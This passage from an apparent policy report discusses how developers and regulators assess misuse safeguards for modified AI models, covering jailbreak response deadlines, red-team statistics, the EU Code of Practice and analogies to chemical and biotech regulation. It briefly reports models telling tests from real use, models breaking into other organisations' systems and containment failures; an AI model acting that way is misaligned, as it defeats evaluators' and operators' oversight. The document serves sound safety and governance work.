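Safeguards can weaken after launch, because far more people then look for ways around them and may share what they find. The imagined company therefore follows three policies. It deploys only if the estimated risk is below T. It keeps testing while the model is in use, and lets the red team buy or copy jailbreaks that circulate online. If it predicts from these tests that the risk will exceed T, it improves the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

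Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary and show how to check whether it is short enough. They simulate a deployment in which attempts start at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working entirely. Attackers partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue as fast as they could with an unprotected model. In the example, the annual risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a company that responds within one month has time to spare.

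This margin exists only because the harm in this scenario takes months of work. If a jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days, taking a month to respond would be far too slow. The paper recommends that developers rehearse their response before launch and respond as quickly as they can, even when the modelling allows more time.

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is an example of a real response. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the US Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the reported jailbreak and disable access to the model. The order came three days after launch and barred only foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everyone. Access returned 19 days later, within the month that the example safety case allows.

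The repair was a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, notes that the filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, but CNAS describes its severity as contested. Developers should therefore not count on a government to accept their estimate of how long they can safely wait.

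A downstream developer can prepare for this by sorting its users, for instance by country, customer and type of work, so that it can suspend one group without closing the service. It can also set different deadlines for different failures. Anthropic proposes to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, and is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. A company with ten employees cannot staff such a team and would have to rely on automatic stops outside working hours.

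The safety case should state the deadlines for acting on outside reports. At present, companies decide for themselves how quickly to act. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many leading developers, but they dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables and do not guarantee that they will act.

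### Objections and the replies to them

The argument suits harms that take a long time and many requests. Clymer and colleagues concede that it is hard to justify when a few answers could cause significant harm, and they leave such fast harms as an open problem. In these cases the attacker has to defeat the safeguards only a few times, and the developer may have no time to respond. For a security company whose model can write a working attack in one answer, the calculation offers little reassurance, and the company would have to rely mainly on strict limits on users or on what the product can output.

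Some harms can also be reached by so many routes that no set of test requests can cover them all. The paper suggests testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to harmless work. If testers cannot get the model to help with those, they probably cannot get help with harder or more obviously harmful ones. The developer has to support this inference with evidence or expert judgement. It seems less reliable for a specialist model whose training may have made some hazardous tasks much easier than others.

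A more basic complaint is that the result looks precise but rests on guesses. Nobody knows how many people a year try to cause a given catastrophe, and in the worked example, changing this number alone can change the decision. The authors accept that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but reply that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none and that a developer can choose cautious values. They also warn that too much caution leads to false alarms and unnecessary burdens on companies. Shah and colleagues similarly hold that red teams can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

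The reply is reasonable if the developer reports a range. In the example, a regulator learns more from reading that the deployment passes with up to 175 random attempts but fails if patient attackers get through vetting than from the figure 0.029. The calculation also shows that vetting could achieve more than a small improvement in the filters, and this comparison depends less on the number of attempts.

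Several simplifying assumptions could make the estimate too low. It assumes a fixed number of attempts, although an AI model that makes a crime easier might lead more people to attempt it. It also assumes that attempts are independent, although one person's jailbreak can help everyone else. The paper says that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, for example by raising the number of attempts.

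The restriction to novices is harder to correct in this way. A model built for virologists may help a trained attacker more than a beginner, so its developer may be unable to show that the model adds risk only through novices. The developer would then have to make a second estimate for skilled attackers, assuming fewer attempts and a higher chance of success.

Part of the example is also out of date. The 2025 paper argues that the assistant behaves the same in tests as in use, based partly on evidence that models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The *International AI Safety Report* noted in 2026 that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a developer now needs newer evidence. The paper also dismisses the possibility that someone has tampered with the training data, but a company that downloads a model with an unknown history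 has less reason to do so.

The calculation cannot supply the threshold, T. A developer might look for one in upstream companies' safety frameworks, which set out how those companies manage severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve of these frameworks, report that new laws increasingly treat them as a way to hold the companies to account. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the updated frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. A developer that has to choose its own T should do so before seeing the test results.

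A developer can also argue that society will cope with the misuse its safeguards fail to stop. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives the example of hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. In the uplift model, such measures reduce an attack's chance of success or the damage it causes. A small company rarely controls these measures, so it should count only those that already exist.

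### What a small developer can borrow

The full procedure is expensive, but much of it does not depend on the particular model. A downstream developer could take several parts from published work, or from an upstream developer's safety case if the upstream developer is willing to share them.

| Part of the argument | Can a downstream developer reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Structure of the claims | Yes, but it has to check that each claim fits its own model and users |
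| Number of attempts, damage, attackers' patience, success without AI | Yes, for the same route to harm |
| Set of harmful requests | Sometimes, but the requests may be too dangerous to share |
| Time needed to get round bans | Yes, if it uses the same identity checks |
| Success with the unprotected model | Only if it shows that the modification did not raise the capability |
| Time needed to get past refusals and filters | No, because fine-tuning may have weakened the refusals, and the filters may be different |
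| Response plan | No, because it depends on the developer's own staff and systems |

The upstream developer's estimate for the unprotected model is the most valuable evidence to borrow, because it comes from expensive tests with people. If the modification weakened refusals without adding capability, that estimate should still apply, and the downstream developer needs new evidence only for the delay. If the modification added capability, the estimate is too low for the hazard in question.

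Clymer and colleagues observe that a given set of identity checks needs testing only once, so developers can reuse results for bans, and existing studies may already contain the answer. They also allow a developer to test with less dangerous requests if it can show that its safeguards treat them the same way as the real ones. An upstream developer that will not release its own requests might agree to run them against the modified model and report the scores.

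Downstream developers often can't reuse safety evidence from the original model's developer. *Principles for safeguard evaluation* accepts that developers may withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the parties involved. For open models, the evidence may not exist. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading developers of open-weight models rigorously test them for safety. A company that starts from such a model has to produce the evidence itself or choose a better documented model.

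Clymer and colleagues note that experts may not need a quantitative model if the red team's results are extreme, which allows a shorter argument. If getting past the safeguards clearly takes longer than the time the model would save, an attacker gains nothing by trying. Suppose the model would save a novice 40 hours of reading, and skilled testers who spent 300 hours each got no useful answers. A small developer could present that comparison in a page. The comparison would not work for a model that lets a novice do something they could never do alone, because no amount of reading could replace the model's help.

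The method does not carry over to published weights, because one person can remove the protections and share the result with other attackers, and the developer can no longer respond. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to consider the whole range of modified versions that others might produce, and to give auditors full access to the weights. Testing a model only by sending prompts and reading its answers can underestimate the worst case. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it is still unclear how to estimate that worst case rigorously.

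Resistance to tampering could instead support an inability argument, which belongs to the low-risk route. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier works arguing that a model that withstands many kinds of tampering probably lacks the harmful capability altogether. Without evidence of such resistance, a company that publishes its model's weights should assume that attackers will have the unprotected model. In the worked example, it would have to report an uplift of 0.685, which neither the filters nor the vetting would reduce.

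## How a regulator checks the measures

No authority in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom is responsible for approving modified models based on their safeguards against misuse. A regulator that took on this job would have to judge the argument and evidence each developer submits. The most detailed standard it could use is the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The code is meant for the most advanced models, and a ten-person company could not follow all of it, but most of the questions it covers are still relevant to a company that size.

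Suppose that the company with the hospital laboratory model needs a regulator's approval for its six-month pilot with 12 users.

### Completeness and coverage of threats

The reviewer starts by checking that nothing is missing, which takes little expertise. Under the Code, a provider's report to the AI Office has to contain:

- a description of each version of the model on offer, including how the versions differ in risk and safeguards
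- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the provider decided to go ahead
- every safeguard and its limitations
- all test results that help explain the risk, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test

The random samples require almost no effort, and reviewers can learn a lot from them. A reviewer who reads five answers might notice that an automated judge has marked single letters as harmful, as happened in experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. The Code lets small and medium-sized providers give less detail where their size requires it.

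The filing should also name the people responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns this part of the Code into a checklist with four roles: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. A small company will have to combine some of these roles, but at least the person who sells the model should not sign off on its safety tests.

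Next, the reviewer lists the ways harm could happen and looks for a safeguard against each. For the hospital pilot, the list includes a trusted staff member who misuses the answers, a stolen login, theft of the server, theft of the copies at the company's office, and an update that installs an untested version. If the filing doesn't cover the office copies, excellent test results for the filter do not make up for the omission.

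Regulators may need to check restricted deployments especially closely. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, notes that biological risk evaluations have largely focused on standard external deployment. Programmes for vetted users get less consistent attention, although they can materially change a model's risk.

### Whether the tests match the claims

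The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, given how the provider distributes the model. The relevant attack therefore depends on how people can access the model. Hostile fine-tuning is the main danger when the weights are published, but on the hospital's server it matters only if someone steals the model or gains control of the machine.

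Providers must also test each safeguard in proportion to how much the case for deployment depends on it. The hospital's case depends mostly on the staff list, the locked room and the closed network. A filing with fifty pages on the filter and one paragraph on the login system would emphasize the wrong safeguard, even if it were accurate. For each important safeguard, the tests should cover whether it works as planned, whether anyone has bypassed it, and how likely it is to weaken later.

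The testers need enough skill and time. Under the Code, they must be at least as good as the attackers at drawing out what the model can do, and they must test it with the tools that users will have. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

The reviewer then looks at the safety margin, the gap between the developer's estimate of the risk and the level it considers acceptable. The margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests that failed to show its full ability, and attackers who defeat the safeguards. The Code lets the developer choose the size of the margin, but a developer whose estimate is just below its own threshold has left almost no room for these possibilities.

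Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. A regulator of modified models could get much of the benefit by asking each developer why it stopped testing when it did.

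### What 300 blocked attacks prove

Suppose that independent testers make 300 attempts to get forbidden advice about viruses past the safeguards, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^300. The upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If testers try 300 attacks and the safeguards block them all, the testers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such attacks would succeed. When no attack succeeds, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so it takes about 3,000 blocked attacks to support a limit of 0.1%. If one of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

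If 1% of attacks succeed in a test, an attacker who keeps trying would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 independent attempts. That result is therefore more reassuring for a model limited to 12 named users, whose flagged sessions a biosafety officer reads, than for one on a public website with anonymous users.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers tried ten wordings of each of 30 ideas, and the wordings of an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the 300 attempts count as about 30 trials. The limit is then nearly 10%. A reviewer should ask how many different methods the testers used, as well as how many prompts they sent.

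The harder problem is that the result covers only attacks like those tried. Suppose that one real attack in ten uses a new method that works half the time, and that the other nine succeed at the 1% limit:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

The true rate is almost six times the limit from the test, and no number of extra attempts with the old methods would reveal this. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of advanced model developers, describes measuring resistance to new kinds of attack as an active research area. Fixed trials are therefore good for measuring known weaknesses, but finding new ones takes skilled people who change their approach after each failure.

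A test can also find no failures because it can't detect them. To check for this, the testers should run the same 300 requests with the safeguards switched off. If the unprotected model gives few useful answers, the requests were too weak to test the safeguards. The Code requires a similar comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from a model whose full abilities the testers have drawn out.

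### Outside testers

Developers have an interest in passing their own tests, so the Code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model, unless the model passes the comparison with a safe reference model or the provider cannot find suitable evaluators. The provider has to make a real effort to find them, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty if the search fails.

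The Future of Life Institute's text defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. The provider must explain its choice of evaluator and attach any available report, subject to confidentiality. It may not store or analyse the evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission, which prevents it from training a filter on the attacks used to test that filter.

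These rules leave open who decides whether an evaluator is good enough. The AI Office has held a workshop on this question, and the results are in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office is planning another workshop for January 2027 on embedded evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems and staff over an extended period. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission asks who could grade such evaluators and on what grounds a company might redact their reports. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier labs. For the hospital pilot, a few days with the company's engineers and logs would be more proportionate.

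Two government bodies already have relevant expertise. The UK AI Security Institute measures what advanced models can do in dangerous fields and tests their safeguards by attacking them, as in the jailbreak tests described earlier. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The most secure of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Results like these can help a developer choose an open model to modify.

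Both institutes test companies' unreleased models by agreement, but neither licenses models, so a good result is not permission to deploy. In the United States, there was no regular procedure for handling the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards. Government officials improvised and passed on their concerns informally, according to *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds tests for AI models. Either institute is unlikely to test a small downstream developer's model, since both have more advanced ones to examine.

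### Inspecting the restricted environment

An inspector cannot confirm from documents alone that the server in the hospital matches its description, so they have to visit or get remote evidence. The inspector can compare the login record with the staff list, try to reach an outside address from the server, and ask the model to use a forbidden tool. Both the connection and the tool use should fail and leave an entry in the log.

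The inspector should also check that the model file on the server matches the one the testers used. A quick way is to compare the files' cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The inspector can also use the key server's stored attestations to see which software the machine loaded at each start, including between visits.

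An inspector can also check for the Code's security measures, although their purpose is to protect unreleased weights. They include a register of every device that holds a copy of the weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, encryption, background checks, and a review of access permissions at least every six months. A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. In the hospital pilot, mistakes are easiest to find in the register, because the company also holds copies at its own office.

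The Code exempts providers from its security rules for a model that is less capable than one that anyone can download. This is sensible for general models, since a thief would gain little, but copying the exemption would be unsafe for specialized models. An 8-billion-parameter specialist can be weaker than the best open models overall and still be better at the one task that makes it dangerous. A regulator should compare the models' capabilities in the hazardous field.

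### Decision, conditions and re-examination

The regulator can approve the pilot, approve it with conditions, ask for more evidence or refuse. Under the Code, the provider itself decides whether to go ahead, and commits to do so only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The provider must give the AI Office its report by the time it places the model on the market. If the Office considers that the provider is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, as long as an interim report arrives without delay. The public may therefore be using the model before the Office has finished reading the report.

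That arrangement can work for a few large companies in regular contact with the Office. Approval in advance seems safer for a small developer that admits its model may be dangerous, because the regulator will know little about the company and may not be able to undo an early mistake. Waiting for approval delays the developer, so the regulator should set itself a deadline.

Conditions work best if they restate the facts the approval depends on. For the hospital, these would be no more than 12 named users, no internet connection, no new tools, no change to the model file and an end date. An inspector can check each of these, but a condition that the company "maintain appropriate safeguards" would add nothing specific to check.

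The approval should also specify what would reopen it. The Code requires a provider to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. Examples include a condition stated in the report coming true, further training or new tools, a change in how people use the model, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. A serious incident or near miss also counts, even if it involved only a similar model. So if somebody publishes a jailbreak for the open model that the hospital's version is based on, the company should test that version at once.

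A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. This is the most important rule for a regulator of modified models to copy, because refusals can vary a lot between training runs.

The Code sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident according to the type of harm. A provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A small company could meet these deadlines if it prepared the form and chose who would send it before the pilot began.

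### The AI Office's powers and their use so far

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties of providers of general-purpose models. Few downstream developers qualify as providers, so these powers are mainly a guide to what a regulator of modified models would need. As Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains, they escalate:

1. The Office can demand documents and information.
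2. If these are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel (a group of independent experts) issues an alert about systemic risks, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can request access through a software interface or to the source code.
3. It can require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a provider can also face a fine for withholding information or access, and providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

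The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as the Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers kept for cases in which dialogue is not enough. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding, much as a regulator of modified models could attach conditions to an approval.

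The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright among the subjects, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received requests.

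The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, after incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The only enforcement steps these accounts describe are requests for information, so the stronger powers, such as fines and recalls, remain largely untested.

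Staffing may limit enforcement more than legal powers do. When enforcement began, the evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office was then adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the safety unit alone. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

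To gain some of the expertise it lacks, the Office has awarded a contract to a consortium led by FAR.AI to help it monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Over three years, SecureBio will supply existing biological tests, develop new ones and measure how human experts perform on them. A regulator of modified models could reuse such tests, so developers would not each have to create their own.

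### How a weak filing looks

A filing can be poor even if it is long and every statement in it is true. For instance, its results may come from a fixed public test, which gives little idea of how the safeguards would hold up against someone determined to get around them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that publicly described biological benchmarks had all rapidly saturated, meaning models score too highly for the tests to distinguish between them. It also found that the methods behind most other biological evaluations were too opaque to judge.

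| In the filing | Why it is weak | What the reviewer should request |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused 99% of a fixed set of harmful requests. | The developer may have tuned the model on that set, and real attackers change their wording. | Attacks by people who adapt as they go, and requests that the developer has never seen |
| The filter, the refusals and the login each passed a separate test. | They may all miss the same attacks, and faults can arise where they connect. | A test of the whole service, from login to human review |
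| Testing finished in March, and the company retrained the model in May. | The second training run may have weakened the refusals. | Matching hashes for the tested and deployed files, or new tests |
| The company will review the safeguards "as needed". | Nobody has to act when a new jailbreak appears. | A list of triggers, with a deadline and a named person for each |
| No attack succeeded. | Ten attempts and 3,000 attempts would fit this sentence equally well. | The number of attempts, the methods and the testers' hours |
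| The filter catches 95% of harmful requests. | It may also block so much ordinary work that staff switch it off. | The share of harmless requests that it blocks, measured on the users' real work |

A mismatch between the tested and deployed versions of a model is the easiest fault to detect. It is also among the most serious, because it can make every other result irrelevant, and a regulator could reject a filing for this alone. For other faults, the regulator should usually seek more evidence before refusing, since an inexperienced company may have good safeguards but describe them poorly.

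### Prescribed measures, test results or observed outcomes

A regulator can judge a deployment by whether the developer has installed the measures on a prescribed list. This approach is inexpensive and predictable, and it treats companies alike. A small firm knows what to buy, and an inspector can confirm in minutes that every user has a physical security key. But an installed measure may not work. An inspector who checked only that a filter was present would have missed the error that let extra text past one of Anthropic's filters. Lists also go out of date, and the Frontier Model Forum declines to name an ideal combination of safeguards.

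Test results are closer to what the regulator wants to know, and relying on them leaves developers free to find better or cheaper protections. But testing is expensive, requires scarce experts and covers only the attacks tried. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study in an EU collection on general-purpose models, describes safety benchmarks as still in development and proposes combining them with capability measures so that a regulator does not rely on either alone.

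Observed outcomes have the advantage of involving real users and real attackers. They are the best evidence that a filter blocks too much legitimate work. For rare and severe harms, however, they arrive too late and prove too little. Suppose that the hospital pilot ends with no misuse by any of its 12 users, and that the hospital would certainly have noticed any. The same calculation as for the blocked attacks gives:

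1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%

With 95% confidence, fewer than about 22% of similar users would misuse the model over six months. That limit is too high to justify approving a dangerous model for general use.

The Code already mixes the approaches. Its security annex lists specific measures, while its safety rules give examples of measures and require the result to be robust under attack. This division suits modified models too. A regulator can prescribe login rules, encryption and records of copies because good practice in these areas is fairly settled. It should judge refusals and filters by tests, and treat incidents and near misses as reasons to reopen an approval. GovAI's earlier report on biological safeguards sketches how results could combine into "safeguard levels" that match protection to different kinds of attacker. These levels might eventually make the tests easier for small firms to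 use.

### Many small filings and few experts

Williams and colleagues' worry about the number of developers to monitor is easy to put into figures. Suppose that one in ten of the 18,000 organisations that used Microsoft's service for OpenAI models in 2023 had to file once a year, and that an expert spent 20 days on each filing. The regulator would need:

1,800 × 20 / 220 working days ≈ 164 experts

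This is more than four times the size of the AI Office's evaluation unit at the start of enforcement. The experts would also have to come from the same small pool that the developers and their outside testers recruit from.

Standard templates would be the easiest way to reduce the work. GovAI's October report says that biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and formats differ, and it recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps an attacker. STREAM, an existing standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, shows that a shared format is practical. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to check what reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind included and left out. With a standard form, a junior reviewer with no training in virology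 can spot a missing sample size.

Suppose that a template lets the regulator settle nine filings in ten in a single day and spend 20 days on the rest:

(1,620 × 1 + 180 × 20) / 220 ≈ 24 experts

That team is feasible, but developers may get good at filling in the form instead of protecting the model. The regulator should therefore fully review a random sample of the simple-looking filings and tell developers that it does so.

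Accredited private assessors could do more of the testing. This would shift some of the cost to developers but would not add experts, and Christoph describes the pool of evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as very thin. An assessor who depends on repeat business from developers has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator would need to retest a sample of each assessor's work and withdraw accreditation from those who miss too much.

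Pre-approved environments could save the most effort for restricted deployments. A regulator might inspect one company's isolated hosting service thoroughly, then let hundreds of small developers run their models there. Few of them could build anything as secure themselves. Each developer's filing would still need to cover the model, the users and the purpose, but not the network, the hardware or the logging.

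But a single flaw in a shared environment would expose every model in it. OpenAI's containment failures show that even a well-funded company can be wrong about how isolated its systems are. A regulator that relied on shared environments should have its best experts attack them repeatedly, since this protects far more deployments per hour of work than reviewing one developer's filing.

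## Controls accepted in place of proof of safety in other industries

Regulators of chemicals, genetic engineering, medicines and personal data already let people use hazardous things under controls without first proving them harmless. Some of these arrangements are decades old, and official reviewers have counted how often companies broke the terms. Their findings give a rough idea of what a regulator should expect from a mitigation route for modified AI models.

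### Chemical intermediates in closed equipment

Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year has to register it. A normal registration includes data on the substance's hazards, and larger quantities require more data. Above ten tonnes, the company also has to assess whether people can use the substance safely.

An intermediate is a substance that a company makes only in order to turn it into another one. If the company keeps it under "strictly controlled conditions", it can mostly submit just the hazard data that it already holds or can get from others. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) runs the registration system, and ECHA's *Guidance on intermediates* (2023) lists six conditions:

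- Equipment contains the substance throughout its life, including during sampling, cleaning and waste disposal.
- The company uses procedures and control technology to minimise emissions.
- Only trained and authorised staff handle the substance.
- Staff purge or wash the system before they open it for cleaning or maintenance.
- The company also minimises emissions after accidents and wherever waste arises.
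- The site operator documents the handling procedures and strictly supervises them.

Gloves and masks do not count towards these conditions during normal operation. A company can rely on them only for accidents, or for cleaning and maintenance after the special procedures. A regulator of modified models could treat usage policies and warnings like gloves, since they protect only if each user behaves well. A company also cannot justify weak containment by calculating that the resulting exposure is safe. This rule is stricter than the safety case that Clymer and colleagues describe, which allows some failures if the expected harm stays below a threshold.

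The reduced requirements cover only the part of production that stays under control. In one of ECHA's examples, a company makes 2,300 tonnes of a substance a year and uses 1,700 tonnes as an intermediate. The other 600 tonnes determine how much hazard data it must submit. Similarly, a developer that offers the same model to a closed laboratory and to the public should need a full argument that the public version is safe.

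When a manufacturer supplies the intermediate to other companies, it declares that every user has confirmed that it meets the conditions. The manufacturer does not have to see the details of the users' processes, and each company is liable for its own statement. Each company keeps the detailed proof on file, and national inspectors can ask for it.

### What inspectors found at chemical sites

As early as 2011, ECHA reported in *Companies should ensure that their registration dossiers for intermediates comply with REACH* that 86% of more than 400 registrations seemed to lack enough information to show that they qualified.

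The agency then screened about 5,500 registrations by computer. ECHA (2013) found that 2,388 of them, or 43%, listed uses that did not qualify or were very unlikely to qualify. The agency wrote to the 574 companies responsible, which updated 1,844 registrations. Only 39 of those became full registrations with the normal hazard data. Many of the other companies had probably described a sound process badly, but some may have improved the description without fixing the process.

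ECHA's *Forum Final Report on the Pilot Project on Intermediates* (2013) describes 14 cases in which national inspectors visited sites because the companies' written answers had left questions open. In 13 of them, the company met the conditions. In the other, it did not, because the inspector could touch the substance. The head-office unit that handled registrations and the local unit that made the substance had very different knowledge of the rules. The same gap could easily arise at an AI company whose compliance team writes the filing while engineers at a customer's site configure the server.

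A larger round of inspections in 2019 was less reassuring. According to ECHA's *REF-7 project report on registration duties* (2020), inspectors checked 226 intermediates and found that 44 (19%) were not under strictly controlled conditions. They judged 32 of the registrations unacceptable. For 30 intermediates, the company could not document that only trained workers handled the substance. The countries chose which companies to visit, so the results may not represent the whole market. The results of the two rounds are also compatible, because if one site in five failed, inspectors who visited 14 at random would find no more than one failure about a fifth of the time.

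Inspectors also asked all 813 companies in the 2019 project whether they had a system for detecting changes in how a substance was used, and 463 had none. A company without such a system can lose its right to the reduced requirements without realising it. Similarly, a model could stop qualifying for reduced requirements without anyone noticing if staff gradually start using it for new work.

Small firms did not do noticeably worse than large ones: they made up 62% of the companies inspected and had 89 of the 180 cases (49%) of non-compliance with registration duties. This is mildly encouraging for a rule that would apply to many small AI developers, though keeping a chemical in a closed vessel is a more familiar task than testing a filter against skilled attackers.

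A chemical company that fails the conditions can submit a full registration instead, and the company whose substance the inspector could touch did so within the deadline. A developer on the mitigation route often has no such alternative, so it would have to stop running the model until it had repaired the model's environment.

The EU is unlikely to change this arrangement soon. According to a 2026 Council of the EU document, the Commission has dropped its planned legislative revision of REACH for the current mandate and intends to strengthen enforcement instead.

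### Genetically modified micro-organisms in laboratories

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) regulates work with genetically modified micro-organisms under containment, such as in a sealed laboratory. The laboratory assesses the risk of each activity and places it in one of four classes, each with a matching level of containment. The authority has a larger role in riskier activities.

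| Class | Risk | What has to happen before work starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | The laboratory notifies the authority when it first uses the premises. Later class 1 work needs no further notice. |
| 2 | Low | The laboratory notifies the authority of the work. It can start at once in premises that have already qualified for class 2 or higher, and otherwise after 45 days unless the authority objects. |
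| 3 | Moderate | The authority has to consent in writing. It has 45 days to decide if the premises have already qualified for work of the same or a higher class, and 90 days otherwise. |
| 4 | High | The same as for class 3 |

If the class is unclear, the laboratory must use the stricter measures until the authority agrees that the evidence supports weaker ones. This would be a good rule for modified models, whose hazard tests are often inconclusive, because it gives the developer a reason to collect better evidence.

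The authority checks whether the risk assessment is correct and whether the containment is suitable. It can attach conditions, set a time limit or suspend the work. If a containment failure could seriously endanger people outside the laboratory, an emergency plan must be in place before work begins. Laboratories must report accidents immediately, and the European Commission keeps a register of accidents with an analysis of their causes. A laboratory can keep some commercial details confidential, but not the class of the work, the containment measures or the evaluation of foreseeable harm.

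Even strict containment can fail through neglected infrastructure. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in southern England and infected cattle on nearby farms. The site operated at the highest level of containment under separate British rules for animal diseases. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old drains shared by a research institute and a vaccine company. A regulator that approves one hosting service for many AI developers should therefore establish who maintains each shared part.

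The directive on contained use does not cover the deliberate release of organisms, which has its own directive and risk assessment. The EU justifies caution about escapes on the grounds that micro-organisms can reproduce and spread across borders. The release rules can also change separately. The European Parliament's *Placing on the market of genetically modified micro-organisms* summarises a December 2025 proposal that would amend them for products containing such organisms. EU governments agreed their negotiating position in June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul*.

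AI regulators could make the same distinction between hosting a model and publishing its weights. Approval to run a dangerous model on a hospital's closed server would then not allow the developer to publish its weights, however well the pilot went.

### Dangerous medicines under restricted distribution

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug whose risks might otherwise outweigh its benefits if the manufacturer runs a safety programme, called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). Some programmes only give patients or doctors information. For the riskiest drugs, which the FDA would otherwise reject or withdraw, it can impose one or more of these restrictions:

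- Only doctors with certain training, experience or certification can prescribe the drug.
- Only certified pharmacies or clinics can dispense it.
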